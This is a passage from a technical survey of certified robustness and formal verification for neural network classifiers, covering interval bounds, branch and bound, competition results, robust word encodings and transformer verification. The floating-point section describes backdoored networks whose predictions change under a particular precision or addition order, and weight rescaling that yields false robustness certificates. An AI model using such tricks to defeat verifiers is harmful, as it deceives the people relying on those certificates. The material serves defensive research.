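There are both positive and negative theorems about plain intervals. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) proves that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some ReLU network approximates the function and has IBP bounds on every box in the region that are within that tolerance of the function's minimum and maximum on the box. Intervals are therefore precise enough in principle, but the proof constructs a special network and gives no reason to expect training to find one like it.

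Mirman and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for any network classifying three points, IBP fails on some valid specification. In this theorem, the network is fixed before the specification is chosen. Baader and colleagues fix the function and tolerance before choosing the network, so both theorems can be true. Mirman and colleagues also prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, spaced 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an IBP proof of robustness at that radius. A robust classifier exists because the regions around the points don't overlap.

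### Splitting until every case is decided

Complete verifiers get past the barrier by removing the unstable neurons. Most use branch and bound, which *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) describes for ReLU networks. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin and runs an attack. If the bound is positive, the example is robust, and if the attack succeeds, it isn't. Otherwise the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and splits the problem in two, with the neuron's input negative in one half and positive in the other. The ReLU is linear in each half, so the bounds usually get tighter. The verifier repeats this until it has decided every part.

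In the four-neuron example, splitting on the sign of x_1 + x_2 settles h_1 and h_2, but the limit stays at −1 because of the other pair. Splitting on the sign of x_1 − x_2 as well leaves four cases without any unstable neuron:

| x_1 + x_2 | x_1 − x_2 | Sum of the four neurons | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2x_1 | 1 |
| positive | negative | 2x_2 | 1 |
| negative | positive | −2x_2 | 1 |
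| negative | negative | −2x_1 | 1 |

All four limits are positive and exact, so the verifier certifies the example.

With k unstable neurons, a complete verifier may have to check up to 2^k cases, or about 10^15 for k = 50. Good bounds settle most of them early, and training can help. De Palma and colleagues' method, IBP-R, penalises the area of each unstable neuron's triangle relaxation, which is half the product of the neuron's upper bound and the absolute value of its lower bound. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they gave their verifier up to 1,800 seconds per image. On average, attacks failed on 66.39% of images, 4.4 points more than the verifier could certify, so the gap didn't close.

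### Is this cheaper than enumerating encodings?

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. No known algorithm solves it quickly in every case.

We can see why by turning a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or not b or c", and a solution is a choice of true or false for each variable that satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 when this clause fails and 0 otherwise. Let the margin be the sum of one such neuron per clause, minus 0.5. It is negative only if every clause holds, so the classifier is robust exactly when the puzzle has no solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition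 (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes 100 problems built from such puzzles, with two extra neurons per variable to rule out fractions.

Enumeration has the same difficulty. If each word of a text has two reachable encodings, represented as 0 and 1, testing robustness on this network means solving the puzzle, and enumeration tries up to 2^n combinations for n words. Enumeration's advantage is that the encoding function limits the number of combinations before anyone trains a classifier. With branch and bound, the number of cases depends on how many neurons are unstable, which is determined by the trained weights and the size of the box.

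For text, a complete verifier is exact only for the region we give it, such as a box around word vectors. As in the earlier example of one word with two versions, it can report a counterexample at a point between them that doesn't correspond to any text. Its result on the box is therefore only a lower bound on robust accuracy. To make it exact, we would have to restrict the verifier to the points that represent permitted words, for example with a yes-or-no variable for each word, and this would give it more variables to split on.

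### What complete verifiers can handle in 2026

The 2026 competition used networks of very different sizes:

| Task | Parameters | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| CIFAR-10, small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds |
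| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 seconds |
| ImageNet, VGG16 network | 138 million | 20 minutes on average |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. However, the people who propose the problems also choose their difficulty, and some of the VGG16 problems let the attacker change only one pixel.

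The sentence problems are also easier to verify than they may seem, because a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers and the verifier checks only the two-layer network that takes those numbers as input. The box surrounds a sample of rewordings that the benchmark's organisers generated, so a proof doesn't cover every possible rewording.

Undecided cases can still leave it unclear which of two networks is more robust. The competition report gives results for two CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255, allowing 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. The standard-width network has a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of images undecided. The wider one has 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided. Robust accuracy could therefore be as high as 72.62% for the standard-width network and 74.61% for the wider one, so the wider network may be more robust despite its lower certified accuracy.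 Its 1,433 undecided images took more than 16 days of computing time.

### A certificate for text edits without intervals

Boxes are especially awkward when the attacker can insert or delete characters, because the text changes length. Abad Rocamora and colleagues avoid them with a method called LipsLev. It uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. Here the unit is one single-character edit. If G is the constant for the margin, then k edits can lower the margin by at most kG, and the classifier is robust to them if

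margin > kG

With a margin of 0.9 and G = 0.4, for example, no two edits can change the label.

For a network with one convolutional layer, G is the product of three numbers: the most that one edit can change the character vectors, the most that the layer can amplify that change, and the size of the difference between the two classes' final weights. The method measures changes inside the network with a version of edit distance for sequences of vectors, in which inserting or deleting a vector adds that vector's length to the distance. During training, it divides each layer's output by the layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps G at 1 or below.

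Checking every single edit by brute force was feasible, so the table shows how much each certificate misses. All figures are percentages and come from models whose constants use Euclidean length.

| Data | Standard accuracy | Exact, 1 edit | IBP, 1 edit | LipsLev, 1 edit | LipsLev, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80 | 62.07 | 29.10 | 38.80 | 13.93 |
| SST-2 | 69.95 | 48.78 | 16.06 | 14.57 | 0.73 |
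| IMDB | 60.60 | 46.73 | 37.57 | 8.67 | 0.87 |
| Fake-News (50 articles) | 98.00 | 88.67 | 87.33 | 87.33 | 71.33 |

LipsLev's bound is better than IBP's on AG News, but 23 points below the exact figure, and on IMDB it is far worse than IBP's. LipsLev is much faster, taking about 0.01 seconds per AG News text, compared with 29 seconds for brute force and 32 for IBP. IBP is slower than brute force for single edits because it has to run the first layer on every edited text before it can compute interval bounds, and it gives only a lower bound on robust accuracy, while brute force gives the exact figure. With two edits, neither brute force nor IBP was practical.

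The constraint on G also lowers standard accuracy. A similar SST-2 network trained without it classified 87.2% of validation sentences correctly, but its G was 129 and LipsLev certified none of them.

### Which arithmetic does the proof cover?

Most proofs describe a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed program rounds every result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 from left to right gives 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1. Graphics processors often split long sums into parts and add them in an order that can vary from run to run.

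Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an IBP interval always contains the real-number result if the verifier rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. The interval also contains the program's result if the verifier follows the program's order of operations, precision and rounding. If the order is unknown or varies, the interval can miss the program's result even for a sum of fixed numbers, where the starting box has zero width. Szász and colleagues then hid components in a network that change its predictions under a particular precision or order of addition. Every verifier they tested missed at least one of these backdoors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already presented inputs that proved two verifiers wrong.

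The danger seems small for networks that nobody has tampered with. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a certifier that does its own calculations exactly. On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found them only at radii of about two millionths or less, and none between real images at the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3.

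Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and subtracted the effect again in the output layer. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but the large numbers magnify the rounding errors. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. A search found real counterexamples for 24 of these. The same trick on CIFAR-10 produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. Rounding therefore matters most when we certify a network whose weights come from someone we don't trust. His solution is to increase the required margin to allow for the worst rounding error anywhere in the region. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly on his models, except on CIFAR-10.

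Another option is to verify the program's code directly, but this is much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) compares eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 problems. In their best settings, CBMC solved 375 and got 69 wrong, while ESBMC made no mistakes but solved only 162 and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner was among them, with one such case.

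Enumeration avoids the mismatch between proof and program because it runs the program itself on every reachable encoding. This holds only if the test uses the same hardware, software and settings as deployment. Szász and colleagues found that even the number of inputs processed together can change the order of additions. An encoding with a margin close to zero could therefore pass the test and still get the wrong label in deployment.

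## What does the collapse cost, and where does it fail?

Enumeration is practical only because the encoding removes most of the differences between altered sentences, some of which the classifier could have used. Jones and colleagues measured the loss on six GLUE tasks. For each task, they fine-tuned BERT separately on the original text, on the original text plus four randomly altered copies of every example, on text passed through a typo corrector, and on text encoded with each of their two sets of clusters.

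They could compute exact robust accuracy only for the two systems with encodings. They also ran a beam search attack on all five systems, which alters one word at a time, tries only a few typos per word, and carries forward the five most damaging versions of the sentence. The table gives averages over the six tasks, in per cent.

| System | Standard | Under attack | Exact robust |
|---|---|---|---|
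| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not feasible |
| BERT with altered training copies | 83.1 | 12.2 | not feasible |
| Typo corrector and BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | not feasible |
| Connected components and BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Agglomerative clusters and BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The exact robust accuracy for agglomerative clusters is 36 points higher than the typo corrector's accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound on the corrector's robust accuracy. The attack search overestimated robust accuracy by only 2.1 points for agglomerative clusters. It may overestimate by much more for the three systems without encodings, where the attacker can choose from far more distinct inputs.

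Plain BERT is 10.1 points more accurate on unaltered text, so the value of the encoding depends on how often someone attacks. If an attacker alters a share q of the inputs, using an attack at least as strong as the beam search, BERT gets at most 86.2(1 − q) + 6.6q per cent right, and the system with agglomerative clusters gets at least 76.1(1 − q) + 71.3q. These bounds are equal at q = 10.1/74.8, or about 13.5%. Above that share the encoding is certainly more accurate on average, and the true break-even point may be lower.

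### Where the points go

The averages hide large differences between tasks. For agglomerative clusters, the next table splits the loss into the points BERT loses on unaltered text and the further points it loses to typos.

| Task | BERT, standard | Encoded, standard | Encoded, exact robust | Lost to the encoding | Lost to typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 87.7 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
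| QQP | 91.3 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 10.7 | 2.4 |
| RTE | 71.1 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 11.9 | 9.4 |
| QNLI | 88.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 | 12.0 | 4.7 |
| MNLI | 84.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 15.5 | 6.3 |

On every task, the encoding itself lowers accuracy more than the typos that still get through. The share of inputs that must be attacked for the encoding to break even is at most 5% for MRPC but could be as high as 20% for MNLI.

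The encoded BERT's exact robust accuracy on RTE is only 49.8%, which is lower than that of a program that ignores the text and always gives the more common label. RTE has two labels, so that program's robust accuracy is at least 50%.

### Why merging costs accuracy

Two inputs with the same encoding always get the same answer. In MNLI, for example, the premise "She bought a boat" entails the hypothesis "She bought a boat" but not "She bought a boot". Changing the "a" in "boat" to "o" is a permitted typo, so connected components give "boat" and "boot" the same encoding. The classifier then receives the same input for both sentence pairs and must get at least one wrong.

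For each encoding, a classifier does best by predicting the most common label among the inputs that share it. If ten equally likely inputs share an encoding and eight of them are positive, no classifier can get more than eight right. A larger model or more training data doesn't raise this limit.

Some of the errors would occur without an encoding too. An attacker can turn "boat" into "boot", so the two examples share an altered version but need different labels. No classifier can be robust on both. Plain BERT could still get both right on unaltered text, which the encoded system can't do.

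Other errors come only from the choice of clusters. Connected components also merge some words that share no typo, such as "at" and "about". If two sentences differ only in these words and need different labels, a classifier without the encoding could in principle be robust on both.

Some of the accuracy loss probably also comes from replacing so many words that BERT's input no longer resembles its pretraining text. A model pretrained on encoded text might avoid some of this part of the loss, but the reported figures don't separate it from the errors that merging makes unavoidable.

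### Choosing how much to merge

When the clustering weight γ is 0, which gives connected components, standard and robust accuracy on SST-2 are almost equal. As γ rises and fewer words share an encoding, standard accuracy increases, robust accuracy first rises and then falls, and the gap between them widens.

Switching from connected components to agglomerative clusters at γ = 0.3 raised average standard accuracy by 3.4 points and exact robust accuracy by 1.3 points. (The paper's text gives the gain in standard accuracy as 2.8 points, but its table lists 2.8 as the gain in accuracy under attack.) On QQP, robust accuracy fell from 82.2% to 81.4%. Jones and colleagues tuned γ on SST-2, so a different value might have worked better on QQP.

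Standard accuracy falls less when the attacker can only reorder the inner letters of each word, because few words then need to share an encoding ("trail" and "trial" do). It averages 81.4%, 4.8 points below plain BERT's, and exact robust accuracy is the same because every sentence has only one reachable encoding. A beam-search attack using the same kind of scrambling reduces plain BERT's accuracy to 15.7%.

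The loss in accuracy again varies by task, with drops of 0.6 points on SST-2, 8.4 on MNLI and 9.7 on RTE, and none on MRPC. The encoded classifier is perfectly stable on all six tasks but still gets 38.6% of the RTE examples wrong.

### Comparing exact figures with bounds

One model's exact robust accuracy can be lower than another model's lower bound, because "exact" describes how the accuracy was measured. Among Huang and colleagues' character models, IBP verified close to 73.1% of sentences for the IBP-trained model, far above the adversarially trained model's exact robust accuracy of 25.8%.

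We can sometimes rank two models without knowing the exact robust accuracy of either. On IMDB, the IBP-trained convolutional network of Jia and colleagues has a certified accuracy of 74.2%, while the version trained with data augmentation scored 35.2% under attack, so the IBP-trained network is more robust on that test set.

A comparison in the robust encodings paper confuses accuracy under a specific attack with accuracy found by exhaustive search. Jones and colleagues report that the certified model of Huang and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 74.9% on SST-2 when an attacker may substitute three characters. In the results table of Huang and colleagues, 74.9% is the adversarially trained model's accuracy under the HotFlip attack. The IBP-trained model's accuracy is 73.1%, measured by exhaustive search.

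With the correct number, the lead of the agglomerative clusters on SST-2 grows from 5.8 points to 7.6. But the two accuracies being compared are measured against different sets of perturbations, neither of which contains the other. The attacker in the IBP study can change a word's first letter, as in "choose tour reaction" for "choose your reaction", and can make several substitutions in one word. The attacker in the encoding study can do neither, but can insert, delete and swap letters and can alter every word in the sentence.

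The classifiers also differ, since one is BERT and the other is a shallow character-level convolutional network with 74.2% standard accuracy after IBP training. We can't tell how much of the 7.6 points comes from the encoding. Jones and colleagues also say that their robust accuracy is higher than the convolutional network's standard accuracy. That is true of the character models, whose standard accuracy is at most 79.8%, but not of the word models, which reach 85.4%.

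Their comparison with the typo corrector's original test is sounder. Its developers reported 75.0% on SST-2 against an attacker limited to one typo per sentence. Every sentence with one such typo is also in the larger perturbation set, so the encoded system must get at least 80.7% against that weaker attacker.

### Encoding synonyms

The same approach can protect against word substitutions. In *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) went through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. For each word without a code, they looked up its ten nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in a space of word vectors. If any neighbours already had codes, the word took the code of the closest of them. Otherwise it became its own code. They then gave the same code to any neighbours that still lacked one.

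They tested the encoding with BERT on film reviews (IMDB), news articles (AG News) and questions sorted into ten topics (Yahoo! Answers). The attack columns give the lowest accuracy, in per cent, under three search attacks.

| Data | BERT, standard | Encoded, standard | BERT, attacked | Encoded, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 92.3 | 89.5 | 24.5 | 89.3 |
| AG News | 94.6 | 94.1 | 58.5 | 88.5 |
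| Yahoo! Answers | 77.7 | 76.2 | 15.7 | 66.4 |

BERT loses less than three points on each of these tasks when synonyms are merged, much less than it lost on most GLUE tasks when words with similar spellings were merged. That makes sense, because swapping a word for a synonym usually leaves the correct label unchanged. These tasks may also be less sensitive to changed words. When Wang and colleagues replaced a random 10% of the words in AG News articles with arbitrary words, the accuracy of a normally trained convolutional network fell by only 2.4%. A classifier that compares two sentences word by word would probably lose more accuracy.

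IBP training is sometimes the stronger defence. With a convolutional network on AG News, it kept accuracy at 85.0% or higher under the three attacks, compared with 80.0% for the encoding.

All the attacked figures come from searches on 200 sampled texts, so they are upper bounds on robust accuracy for those texts. Enumeration could in principle give the exact values, since the encoding treats each word separately. But a word and its synonyms don't always share a code. Suppose "film" is close to "picture" and "picture" is close to "image", but "film" and "image" are too far apart to count as synonyms. If the procedure reaches them in the order "film", "image", "picture", then "picture" gets the same code as "film", while "image" might keep its own code. In that case, an attacker who replaces "picture" with "image" changes the encoding.

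Wang and colleagues found that going through the words in random order made the defence much weaker than going through them by frequency. The remaining splits take a lot of computation to check in long texts. If 20 words in a review can each reach two codes, the review has 2^20 encodings, or about a million.

### Pixels near a rounding boundary

Images are harder because brightness has no natural gaps like those between words. In *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018) replaced every pixel with the nearest value from a short list before classifying the image. Ordinary gradient attacks fail against this rounding because a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. Their attack avoids this problem by calculating gradients through a smooth approximation of the rounding.

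On MNIST, two values were enough to raise a normally trained network's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.35% at a radius of 0.3, and an adversarially trained network's from 92.72% to 97.24%. Using 300 values on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy only slightly, from 4.2% to 7.6% for the normally trained network at a radius of 2/255 and from 45.5% to 46.9% for the adversarially trained one at 8/255.

They also enumerated the reachable encodings of 10,000 MNIST test images, giving up on any image with more than about a billion encodings at radius 0.1, or 34 million at radii 0.2 and 0.3.

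| Radius | Right on every encoding | Wrong on at least one | Too many to list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.30% |
| 0.2 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.3 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

At a radius of 0.1, this beat 94.18%, the best certified result Chen and colleagues knew of. At 0.3, the method certifies almost nothing because the lists are too long, even though the attack results suggest that the classifier is still quite robust.

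Jones and colleagues describe the MNIST figures as exact, but Chen and colleagues call them a lower bound, which is more accurate. They count an image with too many encodings as a failure. Their rule for listing values can also include some that no permitted change reaches. It lists every value c for which

distance from the pixel to c < distance from the pixel to its nearest value + 2ε

where ε is the radius. Take a pixel at 0, values at 0.2 and 0.6, and a radius of 0.25. The rule includes 0.6, since 0.6 < 0.2 + 0.5. But the attacker can raise the pixel only to 0.25, which still rounds to 0.2.

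The lists grow because of pixels near a rounding boundary. When pixels round to 0 or 1, the boundary is at 0.5, so only pixels between 0.4 and 0.6 can switch at a radius of 0.1, but the range widens to 0.2 to 0.8 at a radius of 0.3. The method works on MNIST at small radii because most MNIST pixels are almost black or almost white. Even so, Chen and colleagues report that about 47 of the 784 pixels in the median image can switch, which gives 2^47 encodings, or about 10^14. For the median CIFAR-10 image, they estimate 300^276 encodings, or about 10^684, far more than the number of typo versions of an average SST-2 sentence.

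Better rounding can't remove the boundaries. If no permitted change ever altered a pixel's code, at any brightness, we could go from black to white in steps no larger than the radius without changing the code, so black and white would have the same code. The chain from "at" through "abet" to "about" works the same way, but English words leave gaps where such chains end.

Chen and colleagues show the trade-off with a one-pixel image. They divide the brightness scale into ten equal intervals with alternating labels and let the attacker shift the pixel by 0.1. With ten codes, one per interval, a classifier can label every unaltered image correctly, but the attacker can always reach an interval with the other label, so robust accuracy is zero. With two codes that cover five intervals each, accuracy is at most 60% on unaltered images and 40% under attack. They argue that a normally trained network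 divides the space around a photograph in a similarly irregular way, so codes that preserve accuracy also let the attacker reach a wrong answer.

### Edits that word-by-word encoding can't absorb

Typos and synonyms suit enumeration because we can list the options for each word separately. Jones and colleagues expect inserted sentences and changes to sentence structure to be harder.

If an attacker may add any text before or after a film review, no encoding can stay the same under every addition and still distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. A positive review followed by a negative one is an altered version of both, so both must have its encoding, and the classifier can't tell them apart. The same argument applies to any two reviews. No other defence could be robust on both the positive and the negative review either, so the only remedy is to narrow the perturbation set. For example,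 if the attacker could only add one of twenty fixed sentences at the end, we could test all twenty.

The first obstacle with paraphrases is specifying the set. A paraphrase can change a sentence's words, their order and their number at once, so listing substitutes for each word no longer covers the possibilities. We could generate 1,000 paraphrases with a language model and test each one, but the result would be exact only for those 1,000.

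Context could reduce the information lost by merging words. In "I visited my aut", the neighbouring words suggest "aunt" rather than "at", and Jones and colleagues note that a perfect corrector would keep every word distinct and still be completely stable. But the attacker can alter the neighbouring words too. If a corrector looks at one word on each side, we have to check 78 × 182 × 78 = 1,107,288 combinations of typos to find its possible outputs for "movie" in "the movie was", compared with 182 if it looks at "movie" alone. That is still feasible for one word, but we could no longer freely combine the words' lists, and a corrector that reads the whole sentence would bring back the original problem.

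### Changes outside the stated set

The encoded BERT's 80.7% on SST-2 doesn't cover changes outside the perturbation set, such as the new first letter in "choose tour reaction". Adding such changes to the set can only lower robust accuracy or leave it the same, because the worst case over a larger set is never better. So 80.7% is an upper bound for every larger set, and the true value there could be as low as zero. A lower bound for the original set doesn't limit how far accuracy can fall on a larger one.

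Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates don't yet make models secure, partly because attackers needn't keep to the set of changes a certificate covers. (They call IBP "exact" because its guarantee is certain rather than statistical, but it still gives only a lower bound.) For images, they show that a certificate for one measure of a change's size may guarantee little for another. If a certificate covers every change to an MNIST image with a Euclidean length of up to 1, and the attacker changes all 784 pixels by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of only 1/√784, or about 0.036, per pixel. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel doesn't cover turning a single black pixel white. Rotating or shifting the image usually falls outside both certificates.

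They also object that a certificate for an individual input shows that the prediction stays the same near that input, but the prediction may be wrong, or an attacker may already have altered the input. Robust accuracy avoids part of this problem because we compute it from original test sentences with known labels. By this measure, the encoded BERT is right on every permitted version of 80.7% of those sentences. For a new sentence, we don't know the label or the original form, so we can't tell whether it belongs with the 80.7%.

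Cullen and colleagues also consider the opposing view that partial protection is still an improvement and that technical users should understand its limits. They reply that the word "guarantee" encourages people to neglect other precautions, but they offer no measurements of this behaviour for certified models. Partial protection does help against typos, raising average accuracy against a determined attacker from at most 6.6% to 71.3%. Users still need a separate defence against an attacker who changes first letters or adds a sentence.

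## What can be certified about large models?

Jones and colleagues (2020) called certified bounds "vacuous" for models like BERT, meaning too loose to certify anything, and gave reasons. In *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022) included a BERT version of Jia and colleagues' IBP method among their baselines. They report its certified accuracy as "N.A." and explain that the bounds grow exponentially with depth until they are too loose to use. Neither paper gives a figure for how loose the bounds are.

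Jones and colleagues blamed tokenisation as well as depth. BERT splits unfamiliar strings into several pieces, so a typo can change how many vectors the network receives, but IBP needs a box with a fixed number of coordinates. Most later verifiers for language models avoid this problem by keeping the number of vectors fixed and letting the vectors of chosen words move a small distance, so their certificates don't cover a typo that splits a word into new pieces.

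Jones and colleagues also blamed BERT's activation function, GELU, because it isn't monotone. Their claim that such functions make the bounds intractable is too strong, since the IBP rule is easy to adapt to GELU. As its input rises, GELU falls from zero to about −0.17 at an input of −0.75, then increases. For an input between −3 and 0, the values at the two ends are about −0.004 and 0, so the usual IBP rule would miss the minimum of −0.17. To fix this, we use −0.17 as the lower limit if the interval contains −0.75. The upper limit is always the larger of the two end values.

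The remaining factor is depth. The earlier calculation for random linear networks suggests enormous boxes after 12 layers, but BERT isn't linear, and much of its computation happens in attention layers, which loosen the bounds differently.

### Why attention is hard to bound

An attention layer lets each position in a text use information from the others. For every position, it computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one position's query by another position's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adds up the products to get a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output is the weighted average of the values. A layer usually has several heads, which each do this with their own parameters.

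In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed what they describe as the first verifier for transformers, which are networks with attention layers. They point out that attention multiplies two uncertain quantities, which ordinary layers never do. If a query and a key both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1, their product x² lies between 0 and 1. IBP treats the two factors as independent, so it gives a range from −1 to 1.

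IBP loses more precision when it computes the weighted average. In the earlier softmax example, two items had scores between 0 and 1, so each weight lay between 0.27 and 0.73. If the values are 10 and 11, the exact range of the output is 10.27 to 10.73. IBP does not use the fact that the weights sum to 1, so it combines both lowest weights, then both highest, and gives a range of about 5.6 to 15.4, which is about 21 times as wide as the exact one.

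Attention also makes every output depend on every word. A verifier that tracks all these dependencies back to the input needs a lot of time and memory. Shi and colleagues avoid some of this work by computing bounds forwards through the attention layers and backwards, as CROWN does, through the others. For a text of n words, this reduces the computation in the backward part by a factor proportional to n.

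### Linear bounds for small transformers

To keep track of products, Shi and colleagues enclose them between two planes. Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Since x − l_x and y − l_y can't be negative, neither can their product, and multiplying it out gives

xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y

In the same way, (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 gives

xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

The right-hand sides are linear, so the verifier can substitute them back towards the input, and effects that cancel at the input also cancel in the bound. On sentiment classifiers, this method gave significantly tighter certificates than interval bound propagation.

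However, each plane touches the true surface only along two edges of the rectangle. If x and y both lie between 0 and 2, one upper plane is 2x. At x = 2 and y = 0 it gives 4, although the product is 0. By symmetry, 2y is also a valid upper bound. It is exact at that point but gives 4 at x = 0 and y = 2, where the product is also 0.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two planes. The smaller of 2x and 2y is the best bound at every point, and we can write it with a ReLU:

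min(2x, 2y) = 2x − ReLU(2x − 2y)

This isn't linear, and keeping both planes for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially. But any line a(2x − 2y) with a between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU, so

xy ≤ 2(1 − a)x + 2ay

Setting a = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane, a = 1 gives the other plane, and a = 0.5 gives x + y. One version of Liu and colleagues' method uses a simple rule to choose between the planes, and a slower version searches for the best mixture of them.

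They tested both on ten transformers for sentiment analysis, including TinyBERT, a compressed version of BERT, with 140 verification tasks for each. The bounds improved on most tasks but took somewhat longer to compute. Liu and colleagues still use the 2020 verifier as their state-of-the-art baseline and say transformer verification is at a very early stage.

DeepT, a verifier published in 2021 by Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, tracks shared variables as affine arithmetic does and reduces their number to save time. According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), it also uses the fact that softmax weights sum to 1, which would remove most of the error in the weighted average above. The 2022 paper's own goal is exact results for transformers that replace softmax with a function called sparsemax.

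### A single attention head of GPT-2

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of how loose these bounds are on a trained language model. The model is GPT-2 small, from 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each and uses vectors with 768 coordinates. Ataei bounds the output of one head at a time, in a chosen direction, when every vector the head reads can move by a small fraction of its length.

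The table gives the median overestimate across all 144 heads and five texts, with five words in view. Ataei divides each overestimate by the output's true range, so 1 means the bound is too high by that entire range. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that optimises the slopes of its bounding lines.

| Movement allowed | IBP | CROWN | α-CROWN | Ataei's certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
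| 0.2% | 9.1 | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

IBP is useless here even for a single head and a movement of 0.1%, so "vacuous" is a fair description for a language model not trained for IBP. We can't infer from this result how IBP training would change a large transformer, but such training made a great difference on shallow networks.

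Linear bounds are far better on one head, but they get worse over several layers. Ataei followed a perturbation through one full layer into a head of the next and examined the part of the effect that a linear approximation misses. His theory predicts that a method that bounds each operation separately will overestimate this part by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's measured errors closely followed the predictions.

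The variance inside a normalisation layer shows where such factors come from. Suppose the squares of 768 numbers add up to at most 1. Any square could equal 1, so a method that bounds each one separately allows a total of 768. Normalisation subtracts the average before squaring, which lowers the factor to 767.

Ataei's own certificate is tighter because it bounds the scores and the values together, but it is slow to compute. The median time per head is 22 seconds with five words in view and 382 seconds with thirteen, so running it on all 144 heads for one thirteen-word text would take about 15 hours. This would produce a separate certificate for each head but no certificate for the model's answer.

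The movements in the table are also tiny. For movements of 1%, only 37% of Ataei's certificates are within a tenth of the output's range, counting heads with up to thirteen words in view. Replacing a word with a synonym probably moves its vector by much more than 1%, although Ataei doesn't measure this.

### Why lists of words are easier than boxes

Ataei also proves that the difficulty comes from multiplying queries by keys, not from softmax. If a query and a key can both vary within boxes, finding the worst case is NP-hard even for a head that reads only two words. Once the score can vary by a little more than 1, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range, unless P = NP.

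If the attacker instead chooses each word from a list, the exact worst case for one head is easy to find. Take a fixed query first. Each word j then has a score s_j and a value h_j in the chosen direction, which depend only on that word, and the head's output is

Σ exp(s_j) h_j / Σ exp(s_j)

The output exceeds some number λ exactly when

Σ exp(s_j)(h_j − λ) > 0

This is a sum with one term per word, so we can maximise each term separately. Suppose two words have two versions each:

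| Version | exp(s) | Value h | Term at λ = 0.60 | Term at λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word A, original | 1 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Word A, substitute | 3 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Word B, original | 1 | 0.0 | −0.60 | −0.65 |
| Word B, substitute | 2 | 0.4 | −0.40 | −0.50 |

At λ = 0.60, the largest terms add up to 0.20, so some combination exceeds 0.60. At λ = 0.65, they add up to −0.05, so no combination exceeds 0.65. Narrowing the range further gives the true maximum of 0.64, which occurs when both substitutes are used. For fifty such words, each test needs only 100 terms, even though there are 2^50 possible texts. If the query word can also change, we repeat the search for each of its versions.

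The shortcut works only for the first layer. Each input vector to the next layer depends on many words at once, so the words no longer have separate lists. An exact answer for the whole network would again require enumerating the combinations, unless an encoding has already reduced their number.

### What enumeration costs on a large model

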